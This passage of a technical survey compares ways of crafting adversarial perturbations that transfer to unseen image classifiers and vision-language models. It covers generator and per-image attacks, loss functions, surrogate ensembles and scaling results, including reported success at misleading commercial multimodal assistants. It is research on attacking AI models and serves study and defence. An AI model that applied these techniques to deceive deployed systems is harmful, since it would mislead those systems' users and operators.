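Suppose the surrogate assigns 99% probability to an image's true class and the generator has not yet changed the image. The gradient of ordinary cross-entropy with respect to the true class's score is $p'_y - 1 = -0.01$, so the image has little influence on training. Under the relativistic loss, all the differences are zero and $r_y$ is 1/1,000, so the gradient is $-0.999$. CDA's paper argues that larger gradients produce stronger attacks. However, CDA trains its generator with Adam, which largely cancels any uniform change in gradient size. If the gradients explain the benefit, it is probably because the relativistic loss gives more weight to images that the surrogate classifies confidently.

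For targeted attacks, CDA's published loss formula adds the clean image's cross-entropy to the altered image's. The generator can't affect the clean image, so the extra term contributes nothing to the generator's gradient. This may be why GAP and CDA scored almost the same when VGG-19 was the surrogate, although CDA scored five to seven points higher with the other two surrogates.

TTP compares the surrogate's output on an altered image, $P'$, with its output on a real picture of the target class, $Q$. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, in both directions:

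$$D_{KL}(P'\,\|\,Q) + D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P'), \qquad D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P') = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p'_k}$$

A classifier might give a real fire truck a 90% probability of being a fire truck and spread the rest over other vehicles. Cross-entropy pushes the altered image towards 100% fire truck, while TTP trains it to match all of these probabilities. The two losses are closely related, since $D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P')$ is cross-entropy with those probabilities as the target, minus a constant. TTP also applies this loss to its altered copies, and adds a term that makes the similarities among altered images resemble those among real target pictures.

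### Changing the loss but not the images

CDA's paper compares ordinary and relativistic cross-entropy on the same paintings, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The relativistic loss raised the fooling rate from 79.21% to 86.95% on VGG-16, and from 73.5% to 81.5% on average over four unseen models. That is more than NAG gained from its last fivefold increase in images.

The benefit seems to depend on the surrogate. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2021) compared GAP and CDA on paintings with five surrogates. CDA transferred better than GAP by 15 points from VGG-16 and 11 points from ResNet-152, but equally well or slightly worse from the other three. With the chest X-ray classifier ChexNet as the surrogate, CDA's average over several training sets was nine points below GAP's.

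TTP's advantage over cross-entropy also shrinks when the other training settings match more closely. In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained generators with cross-entropy on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and kept TTP's other settings. They also tried a version they call logit calibration, which divides the scores by 5 before computing the probabilities. The surrogate was ResNet-50, and the table again averages over four unseen models.

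| Generator | Surrogate | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|
| GAP, as tested by Naseer and colleagues | 96.8% | 64.2% |
| Cross-entropy with TTP's other settings | 97.2% | 76.0% |
| TTP | 97.0% | 79.7% |
| Calibrated cross-entropy | 99.2% | 90.2% |

TTP beat GAP by 15 points, but it beat a generator trained with cross-entropy under TTP's settings by less than four. So most of its lead over GAP seems to come from something other than the loss, such as the smoothing, the altered copies or the length of training. The altered copies probably matter a good deal, since they raised TTP's average success from 63.5% to 78.8% in a test of transfer from ResNet-50 to VGG-16. The effect varied widely between target classes, with success rising from 43.9% to 94.9% for hippopotamus but only from 56.5% to 56.7% for grey owl.

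An experiment by Naseer and colleagues suggests that the loss has a larger effect. They attacked a VGG-16 trained on photographs repainted in artistic styles, and the matching loss more than doubled the success of GAP and CDA before they added smoothing or altered copies. That target is much harder to fool than the models in the table. Weng and colleagues didn't repeat their test with VGG-19 as the surrogate, so we don't know how much of TTP's large lead with that surrogate would remain.

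Calibration works because ordinary cross-entropy stops pushing too soon. With only two classes, the probability of the target class depends on its margin $m$, the lead of its score over the other class's score:

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m/T}}$$

Ordinary cross-entropy uses a temperature of $T = 1$. At a margin of 6, the surrogate already gives the target class a probability of 99.8%, so the gradient is almost zero. But an unseen model has different class boundaries, and fooling it may require a larger margin on the surrogate. With $T = 5$, the probability at the same margin is only 77%, so the generator keeps increasing the margin.

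Calibrating the loss made the generator optimize further against the surrogate, and transfer rose by 14 points. This counts against the idea that a generator transfers better when it falls short of the surrogate's optimum. The calibrated version also reached 87.4% when trained on paintings instead of photographs, so the kind of image mattered much less here than calibrating the loss.

### Disrupting the surrogate's middle layers

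Nakka and Salzmann had already moved away from class scores in 2021. They reasoned that a classifier's early layers detect edges and colours, which take large perturbations to disrupt, while its last layers are specific to its architecture and task. The middle layers respond to textures and look similar from one network to another. Their generator, LTP, maximises the squared distance between the surrogate's middle-layer features $f_\ell$ on the clean and altered images:

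$$\left\| f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x^{adv}) \right\|^2$$

GAP, CDA and LTP generators were trained against each of five surrogate models, and each generator was tested on the other four at a budget of 10. The table shows average fooling rates on the unseen models.

| Training images | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 comics | 71.3% | 75.8% | 88.6% |
| 80,000 paintings | 66.5% | 71.3% | 85.0% |
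| 1.2 million ImageNet photographs | 73.5% | 76.5% | 86.8% |

Switching from GAP to LTP added 13 to 19 points. Switching from the comics to thirty times as many photographs, which also matched the test images, added two points for GAP and subtracted two for LTP. When trained on all 1.2 million photographs, both methods fooled their surrogates about 99% of the time, but the model gap was 25 points for GAP and 13 for LTP.

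Nakka and Salzmann also varied the number of images alone, providing the counterpart to NAG's table that seemed to be missing for generators that take an image as input. With SqueezeNet as the surrogate, all three methods levelled off at around 5,000 ImageNet photographs. If the number of epochs was fixed, the larger sets also had the benefit of more updates, which would make the plateau more surprising.

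Their ChexNet experiments point the same way. The table shows average fooling rates on five ImageNet models.

| Training images | GAP | CDA | LTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 comics | 60.9% | 52.1% | 69.0% |
| 40,000 comics | 60.9% | 51.9% | 70.3% |
| 10,000 paintings | 68.0% | 54.1% | 71.9% |
| 80,000 paintings | 68.0% | 57.5% | 70.7% |

Only CDA may have benefited from more data, gaining 3.4 points with more paintings. In *PGA*, halving the training set usually did some harm, which is consistent with these results because its sets of 2,000 and 4,000 images are below the plateau. These results are also the best evidence so far that generators that take images as input need thousands of training images and gain little from millions.

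The tables don't show that LTP gets its advantage using a little information from a second model, though its training loss involves only one. Nakka and Salzmann chose the layer for each surrogate by trying about five. They found that the best layer did not depend on the target, but as *NAT* points out, an attacker still needs at least one other model to find it.

BIA, a later attack, works on the same layers but minimises the cosine similarity between clean and altered features, so it changes their direction and ignores their size. *NAT* found that such attacks still have a narrow focus. An LTP generator trained against VGG-16 left 424 of the 512 channels in the attacked layer largely unaffected. Each channel detects one kind of pattern, and the most disrupted ones all responded to similar circular textures. An attack like this depends on the unseen model relying on the same texture.

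### Single channels and steadier generators

*NAT* trains a separate generator for each channel, with LTP's loss restricted to that channel. It first trained 512 generators on about 40,000 ImageNet photographs each, ranked them by how well their attacks transferred to DenseNet-121, and then trained the best 40 on all of ImageNet. The table compares the top-ranked generator with older ones, all trained on ImageNet with VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10.

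| Unseen models | GAP | CDA | BIA | LTP | NAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 convolutional | 59.2% | 60.9% | 64.8% | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| 18 hybrid or efficient | 27.2% | 34.2% | 32.7% | 35.4% | 53.6% |
| 7 transformers | 16.0% | 17.9% | 18.9% | 15.5% | 25.0% |

Better losses helped most on convolutional and hybrid models. On transformers, LTP did no better than GAP, and plain noise might achieve much of the same effect. Even NAT changed the predicted label of only a quarter of images on transformers. Even when a generator is trained on all of ImageNet, how well its attacks transfer evidently still depends on the surrogate's architecture.

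DenseNet-121 is one of the 16 convolutional targets, so it isn't strictly unseen for NAT. Without it, NAT still leads LTP by about 13 points. *NAT* also ranked the generators on VGG-16 itself, which lowered the convolutional score only from 96.2% to 95.6%. But that score counts an image as fooled if any of 40 altered versions succeeds, so it hardly tests whether VGG-16 can identify the single best generator.

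Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, leave the attack loss alone and change how the generator builds a perturbation. They noticed that a generator's early layers preserve the outlines of objects and its later layers blur them. Their method keeps a second copy of the generator, the teacher, whose weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the weights $\theta$ in training:

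$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta$$

An extra loss term penalises the generator when its early features differ too much from the teacher's. After training, the attacker uses the teacher to generate attacks. The method needs no extra images and no second surrogate model.

Adding it raised the average fooling rate over 21 models by 7.5 points for CDA and 7.7 for LTP, but by only 1.3 for BIA and 0.1 for Yang and colleagues' generator. CDA gained 6 to 39 points on eleven of the models and almost nothing on the other ten, while LTP improved on all 21.

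Jeong and colleagues attribute the gains to perturbations that stay focused on the object throughout the generator, but their own measurements don't fit this explanation well. They measured how much the overlap between the generator's features and the object varied from layer to layer, and expected less variation to mean better transfer. The variation rose from 2.59 to 2.98 for LTP, which gained the most, and fell from 2.08 to 0.71 for the generator of Yang and colleagues, which hardly gained.

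The result also depends on the extra loss term and where in the generator it is applied. With BIA's loss, the full method raised the fooling rate from 49.4% to 50.7%, but using the averaged teacher without the extra term lowered it to 44.1%. Applying the term to the generator's middle or late layers gave about 48.7%, slightly below the rate for BIA alone.

### More passes through the same images

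Training for longer can also change how closely an attack is tied to its surrogate. When CDA was trained on paintings, extra epochs made its attacks more effective against ordinary classifiers but less effective against hardened ones, even when both were versions of Inception-ResNet-v2.

The generator seems to have specialised in weaknesses that ordinary classifiers share and hardened ones lack. Overfitting to the paintings alone can't explain the fall, because both versions were tested on the same new photographs, and a generator that had memorised its training images should have done worse on both. In the earlier notation, the shared part $c$ depends on which unseen models the attacker is targeting. A single training run can therefore make a pattern more general across ordinary classifiers but less general across all classifiers.

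Training on more images adds updates, as extra passes over the same images do, but it also adds variety. That variety protects against memorising individual images, but not in any obvious way against specialising in ordinary classifiers, because every update still comes from the same ordinary surrogate. Fresh images could still help somewhat, since CDA's paper didn't compare them with repeated images at the same number of updates.

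Training for more epochs doesn't make up for a weaker training method either. When Naseer and colleagues attacked the VGG-16 trained on repainted photographs, TTP trained for one epoch beat GAP and CDA trained for twenty epochs.

To stop training at the right point, as CDA did for hardened targets, an attacker has to test against some hardened model, which provides information that the surrogate and the training images don't. Smoothing the generator's output is a simpler alternative. CDA's early perturbations were smoother than its later ones, and a small Gaussian blur had a similar effect to stopping early. With the generator trained on ImageNet, the blur raised success on the hardened Inception-v3 from 55.4% to 78.6% and lowered it on an ordinary ResNet-152 from 98.1% to 91.8%. On the hardened model, it also cut the lead of the generator trained on paintings over the one trained on ImageNet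 from 14 points to 7, which suggests that part of that lead came from how fine the perturbation patterns were.

CDA's paper attributes the opposite trends to ordinary and hardened models relying on different features, but research on surrogates gives reason to be cautious about that kind of explanation. Stopping the surrogate's own training early also improves transfer, and the usual explanation was that a partly trained classifier relies on more robust features. *Going Further* (2023) found that early stopping also helps with surrogates and targets built on non-robust features. It attributes the decline in transfer as training continues to the surrogate settling into sharp minima, where small changes to its weights greatly increase its loss. Seven optimisers that favour flatter minima produced surrogates whose attacks transferred significantly better. An attacker can therefore reduce overfitting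 to the surrogate by training a better surrogate, without changing the generator's images.

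## Adding surrogate models compared with adding images

The methods in the previous section mostly train against a single surrogate, but an attacker who has several classifiers can train against all of them at once. If dependence on the surrogate is the main obstacle to transfer, this should narrow the model gap, which hardly changed when NAG's training set grew.

### Four surrogates in place of one

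Mopuri and colleagues trained a version of NAG on their usual 10,000 images against VGG-F, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 together. It fooled three unseen models, CaffeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, on an average of 76.40% of images. Generators trained against only one of the four averaged between 60.15% and 71.26%. Training against all four therefore gained 5 points over the best single surrogate and 13 over the average, compared with 4.5 points from training NAG on five times as many images.

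The ensemble's lead over the best single surrogate, VGG-16, may be larger than 5 points. The paper's main results imply that VGG-16 patterns fooled these three models on 64.4% of images, not 71.26%, which would put the ensemble 12 points ahead.

Each of the three unseen models also has a close relative among the four surrogates. VGG-19 resembles VGG-16, ResNet-152 resembles ResNet-50, and CaffeNet and VGG-F are both small early networks. The ensemble might do well because it includes the right relative for each target. If an attacker could pick the best of the four surrogates for each target, the average would be 73.6% by the paper's main results, about three points below the ensemble. Having a relative of every target could therefore explain most of the ensemble's gain over an average surrogate, but apparently not all of it.

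The paper doesn't report how often the four-surrogate generator fooled its own surrogates, but we can estimate it. A generator trained against all seven of NAG's networks fooled these four on an average of 80.6% of images, and generators trained against just one of the four fooled that network on an average of 87.2%. If the unreported rate lies between those two, the model gap was 4 to 11 points, compared with about 24 for the single surrogates.

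Naseer and colleagues ran a similar test with TTP, their targeted generator, replacing one surrogate with four from the same family while keeping the number of photographs at 50,000. Targeted success on DenseNet-121 rose from 45.77% to 71.41% when four VGG networks replaced VGG-19, and from 81.64% to 94.39% when four ResNets replaced ResNet-50. The table averages success over the unseen models. Its surrogate column shows success on VGG-19, DenseNet-121 or ResNet-50 in both rows of each pair. The ResNet rows leave out ResNet-152, which was one of the four surrogates.

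| Surrogates | On the surrogate | Unseen models | Model gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.5% | 37.9% | 61 |
| Four VGGs | 97.3% | 60.5% | 37 |
| DenseNet-121 | 97.6% | 60.4% | 37 |
| Four DenseNets | 96.3% | 82.8% | 13 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.0% | 79.3% | 18 |
| Four ResNets | 96.7% | 92.5% | 4 |

Success on the surrogate fell slightly in all three families, while transfer rose by 13 to 23 points. So the attacks evidently did not just become stronger overall, as NAG's did when it trained on more images. We would expect this if extra surrogates make the attacks depend less on the peculiarities of each one.

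Related surrogates helped a surprising amount, given that Yao and colleagues' bound and the toy example both imply they should help less than unrelated ones. Naseer and colleagues explain the result by showing that two DenseNets recognise the same class in different ways. Generators trained to produce the class "snowmobile" drew mainly the vehicle's blades when the surrogate was DenseNet-121, and a background of pine trees when it was DenseNet-169. Training against both models encourages a generator to include both features.

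The choice of surrogate family still matters more than using four models from it. Attacks trained on ResNet-50 alone transferred to DenseNet-121 better, by 10 points, than attacks trained on four VGGs.

Extra models and altered copies of the training images also seem to fix different problems. In attacks from ResNet-50 on VGG-16, altered copies barely changed the success rate for the target class "grey owl", but using four ResNets raised it from 56.7% to 85.1%. For "French bulldog", altered copies raised the success rate from 49.0% to 63.7%, and adding the other ResNets then left it almost unchanged at 63.3%.

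### AnyAttack: 400 million images and two extra models

AnyAttack, the generator that Zhang and colleagues trained on LAION-400M, is the largest test so far of training on more images. Its surrogate is CLIP, a model that converts images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that each image's embedding is close to its caption's. Many systems that answer questions about images use CLIP or a similar model to process the images.

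Pre-training repeats four steps:

1. Pass a photograph $x_i$ through a frozen CLIP image encoder, ViT-B/32, to get an embedding $z_i$ of 512 numbers.
2. Have the generator turn that embedding into a noise pattern, with a budget of 16.
3. Add the noise to an unrelated photograph.
4. Encode the result as $z_i^{adv}$ and adjust the generator so that this embedding is close to $z_i$ and far from those of the other photographs in the batch.

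For a batch of $n$ photographs, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp\left(z_i\cdot z_i^{adv}/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(z_i\cdot z_j^{adv}/\tau\right)}$$

where the temperature $\tau$ falls from 1 to 0.07 during the first 10,000 steps, so that near misses count for more as training goes on. The method is self-supervised, which means that it needs no labels, because each photograph serves as its own target. This is what makes it practical to train on 400 million pictures from the web. The generator sees only the target photograph and never the one it alters.

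Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned the generator for 20 epochs on a smaller dataset suited to the task. They tried two losses. AnyAttack-Cos maximises the similarity between the altered picture's embedding and the target's. AnyAttack-Bi uses the contrastive loss above in both directions, matching altered pictures to targets and targets to altered pictures. Some versions also add two auxiliary surrogates during fine-tuning. These are vision transformers trained on ImageNet, a ViT-B/16 and a larger ViT-L/14 from the EVA series.

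One test used MSCOCO, a collection of photographs with human-written captions. An attack succeeds if an unseen CLIP model matches the altered picture with the target's caption. Mean recall is the average of six success rates. These measure how often the right match ranks first, in the top five or in the top ten, when searching from picture to text and from text to picture. The last column of the table gives accuracy on SNLI-VE, which tests whether a model can judge if a picture supports a statement. Higher numbers mean a stronger attack on both measures. SU and SASD-WS are per-image attacks.

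| Attack | Recall, CLIP ViT-B/16 | Recall, CLIP ViT-L/14 | SNLI-VE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU-Cos | 20.86 | 11.31 | 13.7 |
| SASD-WS-Cos | 19.30 | 14.36 | 24.3 |
| AnyAttack-Cos | 22.55 | 16.04 | 17.5 |
| AnyAttack-Bi | 26.23 | 17.34 | not tested |
| AnyAttack-Cos with auxiliary models | 25.81 | 27.22 | 44.8 |
| AnyAttack-Bi with auxiliary models | 35.88 | 33.66 | not tested |

SU-Cos and AnyAttack-Cos use the same CLIP encoder as their surrogate and similar losses. AnyAttack-Cos led by 1.7 points on ViT-B/16, 4.7 on ViT-L/14 and 3.8 on SNLI-VE. These are small gains for training on 400 million images, and some of the improvement may come from the fine-tuning or from using a generator at all. SASD-WS, which uses a specially retrained surrogate, beat AnyAttack-Cos by seven points on SNLI-VE.

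Adding the auxiliary models raised recall by 3 to 16 points in the table and SNLI-VE accuracy by 27 points. The pre-training was the same with and without them, so the number of pre-training images can't explain these gains. The auxiliary models also helped when Zhang and colleagues attacked four captioning models. On CIDEr, the usual caption score, AnyAttack-Cos did worse than SASD-WS on all four without the auxiliary models and better on all four with them.

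However, this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of surrogates from that of their kind. The auxiliary models learned from ImageNet rather than from captions, and they have the same basic designs as the two CLIP targets in the table. One well-chosen surrogate might have given much of the benefit of three. Zhang and colleagues could have tested this by fine-tuning with each auxiliary model alone.

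Zhang and colleagues did test a generator without pre-training. On MSCOCO retrieval, training from scratch gave "significantly worse results" than fine-tuning the pre-trained generator. This favours large-scale pre-training, but the pre-trained generator had also had 520,000 more updates, which used 936 million pictures counting repeats. MSCOCO has roughly 100,000 training photographs, so 20 epochs would use only about two million, again counting repeats. A fairer test would pre-train on a random four million LAION pictures for the same 520,000 steps, but they did not report one. Their results therefore don't show whether AnyAttack needed 400 million different pictures or just a long training run.

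### AnyAttack on commercial systems

Zhang and colleagues also attacked two commercial models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, with 100 target pictures. They asked each model how relevant the target's caption was to the altered picture, and counted an answer of "highly" or "partially" relevant as a success. AnyAttack-Cos with auxiliary models succeeded for 31% of pictures on Gemini and 38% on GPT-4o mini. SASD-WS-Cos succeeded for 5% and 28%, and SU-Cos for 0% and 11%. They didn't run this comparison without the auxiliary models, so AnyAttack's lead could come from those models, from its pre-training or from both.

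AnyAttack did far worse in a stricter test on newer systems. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, at the same budget of 16. They asked each model to describe the altered picture and the target picture, and counted the attack as successful if an AI judge scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.5. AnyAttack's average success rate was 2.1%, compared with 36.2% for a per-image attack called M-Attack.

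AnyAttack had plenty of images and used three surrogates, as M-Attack did, so a shortage of either doesn't explain its poor result. The kind of surrogate might explain it, since M-Attack's three were all CLIP encoders, while two of AnyAttack's were not CLIP models. But the attacks also differ in many other ways.

In the same test, how the surrogates were used also mattered a great deal. Nie and colleagues' own method, O-Attack, reached 77.1% with the same three encoders as M-Attack, while a rival with five surrogates reached 64.6%. O-Attack matches the target in several late layers of each surrogate, not only the last. It also switches off random parts of the surrogates at each step, so they vary slightly from step to step. Without this randomness, its average on six of the commercial models fell from 81.4% to 71.2%. An attacker can apparently get some of the benefit of extra surrogates by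 varying the ones they have.

### How transfer grows with the number of surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far the benefit of extra surrogates extends. They chose surrogates at random from a pool of 64 image classifiers, which covered more than twenty families of architecture, and doubled the number from 1 up to 64. They ran targeted per-image attacks on 100 photographs with a budget of 8, and tested them on seven other classifiers. The success rate followed a simple curve,

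$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates, and $\alpha$ and $C$ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling therefore adds the same amount, so going from 32 surrogates to 64 helps as much as going from one to two. The curve has to flatten eventually, since no success rate can exceed 100%, but it had not done so by 64.

The attacker needs a suitable optimiser to get this result. When Liu and colleagues averaged the gradients of up to 30 surrogates in a momentum attack, the gradients increasingly cancelled out and progress stalled. They instead used a method that searches for perturbations on which the surrogates' gradients agree. Momentum attacks also improved with more surrogates, but did not follow the curve.

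Liu and colleagues prove that the loss on the whole population of models approaches its best value at a rate of $1/T$ if the surrogates are drawn independently from that population. They acknowledge that theirs were not, because the surrogates and targets were all public models trained on ImageNet. The logarithmic curve is therefore an empirical observation that the proof does not establish.

These attacks optimise a separate perturbation for each image, without averaging over images. The large gains from adding surrogates suggest that some parts of a perturbation that suit only one image still transfer to unseen models. If none did, adding surrogates would hardly help, as in the first row of the toy example's table.

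Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on both kinds of scaling in *X-Transfer Attacks*. They trained a universal perturbation with a budget of 12 in a single pass through ImageNet, using CLIP encoders as surrogates, and tested it on nine other CLIP encoders and eight sets of photographs. They measured success as the share of an encoder's normal accuracy that the attack destroys.

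| Surrogates available | Success on unseen encoders | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | |
| 16 | 69.2% | 5.2 |
| 32 | 73.6% | 4.4 |
| 64 | 75.6% | 2.0 |

The gains slow here, unlike in Liu and colleagues' curve. One reason is that the attack with 16 surrogates had already removed 97.5% of normal accuracy on one of the eight datasets, so it had almost no room left to improve there. The larger pools also contain larger encoders, so the gains don't come only from having more surrogates.

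With the pool of 16 surrogates, Huang and colleagues picked four at each step, favouring those that the pattern was failing to fool. Picking just one at each step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days of graphics-processor time instead of 8. Using one surrogate per step requires no more gradients than using the same surrogate throughout, so extra computation can't explain the gain. The selection method wasn't crucial, since choosing four at random still gave 66.9%.

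*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) reports a similar saving for per-image attacks. Using two of four surrogates at each step, instead of all four, cut the time from 5.4 minutes to 3.1 and lowered the average success rate on eight targets from 45.2% to 44.4%.

Huang and colleagues also replaced ImageNet with MSCOCO, which has roughly a tenth as many photographs, and kept the pool of 16 surrogates. Success fell by 3.8 points, from 69.2% to 65.4%, whereas cutting the pool from 16 surrogates to one lowered it by 20.8 points. The 3.8-point drop also includes the effects of using a different kind of photograph and, if they again made a single pass, about a tenth as many updates. No other experiment compares adding surrogates with adding images so directly, but this one starts from around 100,000 images, where we would expect the benefit of adding images to have levelled off. With a few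 hundred images, adding more might well help more than adding surrogates.

More surrogates don't help every attack. Huang and colleagues applied their method to ETU, an older universal attack with a more specialised loss. Success on the unseen encoders was 48.2% with 16 surrogates, compared with 49.8% for the original ETU with one. Their own loss only pushes the altered picture's embedding away from that of the unaltered picture. They conclude that an attack needs a general loss of this kind to benefit from many different encoders.

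### Targets unlike any of the surrogates

Hardened models are a harder test because nearly all the surrogates in these experiments were ordinary models. Naseer and colleagues attacked two versions of ResNet-50 trained on adversarial examples. Using four ordinary ResNets as surrogates instead of one raised the targeted success rate from 4.6% to 14.2% on the mildly hardened version, but only from 0.6% to 1.2% on the more strongly hardened one. X-Transfer's patterns reduced accuracy on two hardened CLIP encoders by only 13.4% and 6.6% of its normal level.

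Liu and colleagues had better results, reporting that a large ensemble of ordinary classifiers improved attack success on adversarially trained models by more than 20%. This may be because their ensemble was far more varied than four ResNets. Still, an attack trained on additional ordinary surrogates may still exploit weaknesses that hardened models lack, so an attacker targeting hardened models may need a hardened surrogate more than another ordinary one.

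## Trained generators compared with attacks optimised for each image

If training on many images makes attacks transfer better, generators should beat per-image attacks that use the same surrogate. Early comparisons seemed to confirm this. The paper that introduced CDA reported an advantage for generators in 2019, and in 2021 Naseer and colleagues reported a much larger one for TTP, their targeted generator. They used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, and averaged results over ten target classes and almost 50,000 new images per class.

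| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic repeated steps | 93.74% | 1.38% | 0.92% |
| Momentum | 98.76% | 3.37% | 1.58% |
| Random transformations | 99.01% | 15.47% | 9.14% |
| Random transformations with smoothing | 88.91% | 2.12% | 0.79% |
| Po+Trip, a loss designed for targeted attacks | 99.22% | 19.43% | 12.01% |
| TTP | 97.02% | 81.64% | 78.15% |

The per-image attacks worked well on the surrogate. Their weakness came entirely from the model gap, the drop in success between the surrogate and an unseen model. On DenseNet-121, this gap was 84 points for random transformations and 15 points for TTP.

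Naseer and colleagues ran the per-image attacks with default settings or the original code, and they do not report the number of steps. At least one of these baselines looks badly tuned. Translation smoothing was designed for attacks on hardened models, and it works better against ordinary models with a smaller blur. In their tests, it cut success on DenseNet-121 from 15.47% to 2.12%.

### Per-image attacks that stopped too soon

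The main reply came from Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) in *On Success and Simplicity*. The final version appeared in 2021 and includes a comparison with TTP. They noticed that researchers usually ran targeted per-image attacks for 20 steps or fewer, a habit carried over from untargeted attacks. Untargeted attacks level off quickly, but targeted attacks keep improving for hundreds of steps.

They also replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss, which raises the surrogate's score for the target class before scores are converted to probabilities. All their attacks combined momentum, random transformations and smoothing. The table shows targeted success with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, on 1,000 images, each with its own target class.

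| Loss | Steps | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 20 | 26.9% | 17.3% | 2.4% |
| Cross-entropy | 300 | 42.6% | 30.4% | 4.1% |
| Logit | 20 | 29.3% | 24.0% | 3.0% |
| Logit | 100 | 63.3% | 55.7% | 7.2% |
| Logit | 300 | 72.5% | 62.7% | 9.4% |

On DenseNet-121, switching to the logit loss added only 2 points at 20 steps. Running more steps with the old loss added 16, and making both changes added 46, so most of the logit loss's benefit appeared only with more steps.

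Weng and colleagues repeated the 300-step attack five times and got an average of 71.8% on DenseNet-121, less than a percentage point below the original figure.

Zhao, Liu and Larson explain the benefit of the logit loss by the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy, the problem that calibration also addresses. In the notation used earlier for class scores, the gradient of $-\log p'_t$ with respect to the pixels is

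$$-(1-p'_t)\left(\nabla_x a'_t - \sum_{j \neq t} w_j \nabla_x a'_j\right), \qquad w_j = \frac{p'_j}{1-p'_t}$$

The gradient of the logit loss is just $-\nabla_x a'_t$, without the shrinking factor $1-p'_t$.

The shrinking factor can't be the whole explanation. Momentum rescales every gradient to the same overall size before adding it to the running total, and each step uses only the sign of that total, so the factor shouldn't slow the attack until rounding errors dominate. The logit loss also changes the direction of the attack, because it drops the second term in the brackets. The attack then uses its whole budget to raise the target's score, rather than also lowering the scores of competing classes. The experiments do not separate the effect of this change in direction from that of the shrinking factor.

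Random transformations were also important, giving substantial targeted transfer on their own, while momentum or smoothing alone made little difference. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest that drawing new random settings at every step keeps the attack from relying on details of the surrogate. If so, a per-image attack can get much of the variety it needs from a single image.

### TTP against the improved attack

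Zhao, Liu and Larson compared their 300-step logit attack with TTP on the same 1,000 images and the ten target classes from TTP's own tests. Both attacks used either ResNet-50 alone or four ResNets together.

| Budget | Attack | DenseNet-121, one surrogate | VGG-16, one surrogate | DenseNet-121, four surrogates | VGG-16, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 92.9% | 89.6% |
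| 16 | Logit | 75.9% | 72.5% | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| 8 | TTP | 37.5% | 46.7% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| 8 | Logit | 44.5% | 46.8% | 92.6% | 87.0% |

With one surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, TTP still beat the per-image attacks, but by less than 4 points on DenseNet-121. In the original comparison, it had led the random-transformation attack by 66 points. Most of that earlier lead evidently arose because the per-image attacks were weak.

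The per-image attack came out ahead when both methods used four surrogates. It gained 23.5 points on DenseNet-121 from the three extra models, and TTP gained 13.3. One possible reason is that a per-image attack only has to perturb one picture to fool all four surrogates, while a generator has to do this for every picture with the same weights. Zhao, Liu and Larson suggest instead that TTP had already learned good features of the target class from one model, so it had less to gain.

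The smaller budget also favoured the per-image attack. Zhao, Liu and Larson argue that this is because TTP adds recognisable pieces of the target class to the image, which needs a larger budget. But the cause may simply be that the generator was trained for a budget of 16, so clipping its patterns to 8 distorts them. A per-image attack avoids this problem because it is optimised for whichever budget applies. The comparison at 8 is fair only if the generators were retrained for that budget, and the paper doesn't mention any retraining.

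### Stronger per-image attacks

Later per-image attacks went past TTP even with a single surrogate. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, looked for adversarial examples that keep working when the image changes a little. They reasoned that an example in a flat region of the loss, where nearby images also fool the surrogate, should survive the move to a model with slightly different class boundaries. Their method, RAP, alternates between two operations:

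1. Search around the current image for the small change that most weakens the attack.
2. Take an attack step using the gradient at that weakened point.

As a formula, for a loss $\mathcal{L}$ that the attacker wants to make small,

$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \max_{\|n\|_\infty \le \epsilon_n} \mathcal{L}(x' + n,\, y_t)$$

where $n$ is the weakening change and $y_t$ the target class. Because this slows the attack down at first, the better version of RAP starts only after 100 of the 400 steps.

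Qin and colleagues compared the per-image attack with the released TTP generators on the same ten targets, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16.

| Attack | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP | 79.6% | 78.6% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| Logit, 400 steps | 78.6% | 74.6% | 12.7% | 55.3% |
| Logit with RAP | 90.8% | 87.2% | 35.4% | 71.1% |
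| Logit with dimmed copies | 93.2% | 80.0% | 41.3% | 71.5% |
| Logit with dimmed copies and RAP | 95.7% | 88.1% | 59.3% | 81.0% |

The full method beat TTP by 14.9 points on average, and RAP accounts for 9.5 of those points. Without RAP, a 400-step attack was already 5 points ahead of TTP when it averaged over dimmed copies of the image, a technique from 2019.

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, improved finished adversarial examples instead. They ran 10 more steps that strengthen the surrogate's internal features for the target class and weaken those for the original class, then averaged the images produced along the way. The average lies nearer the middle of a good region than the final image, which tends to land at the edge.

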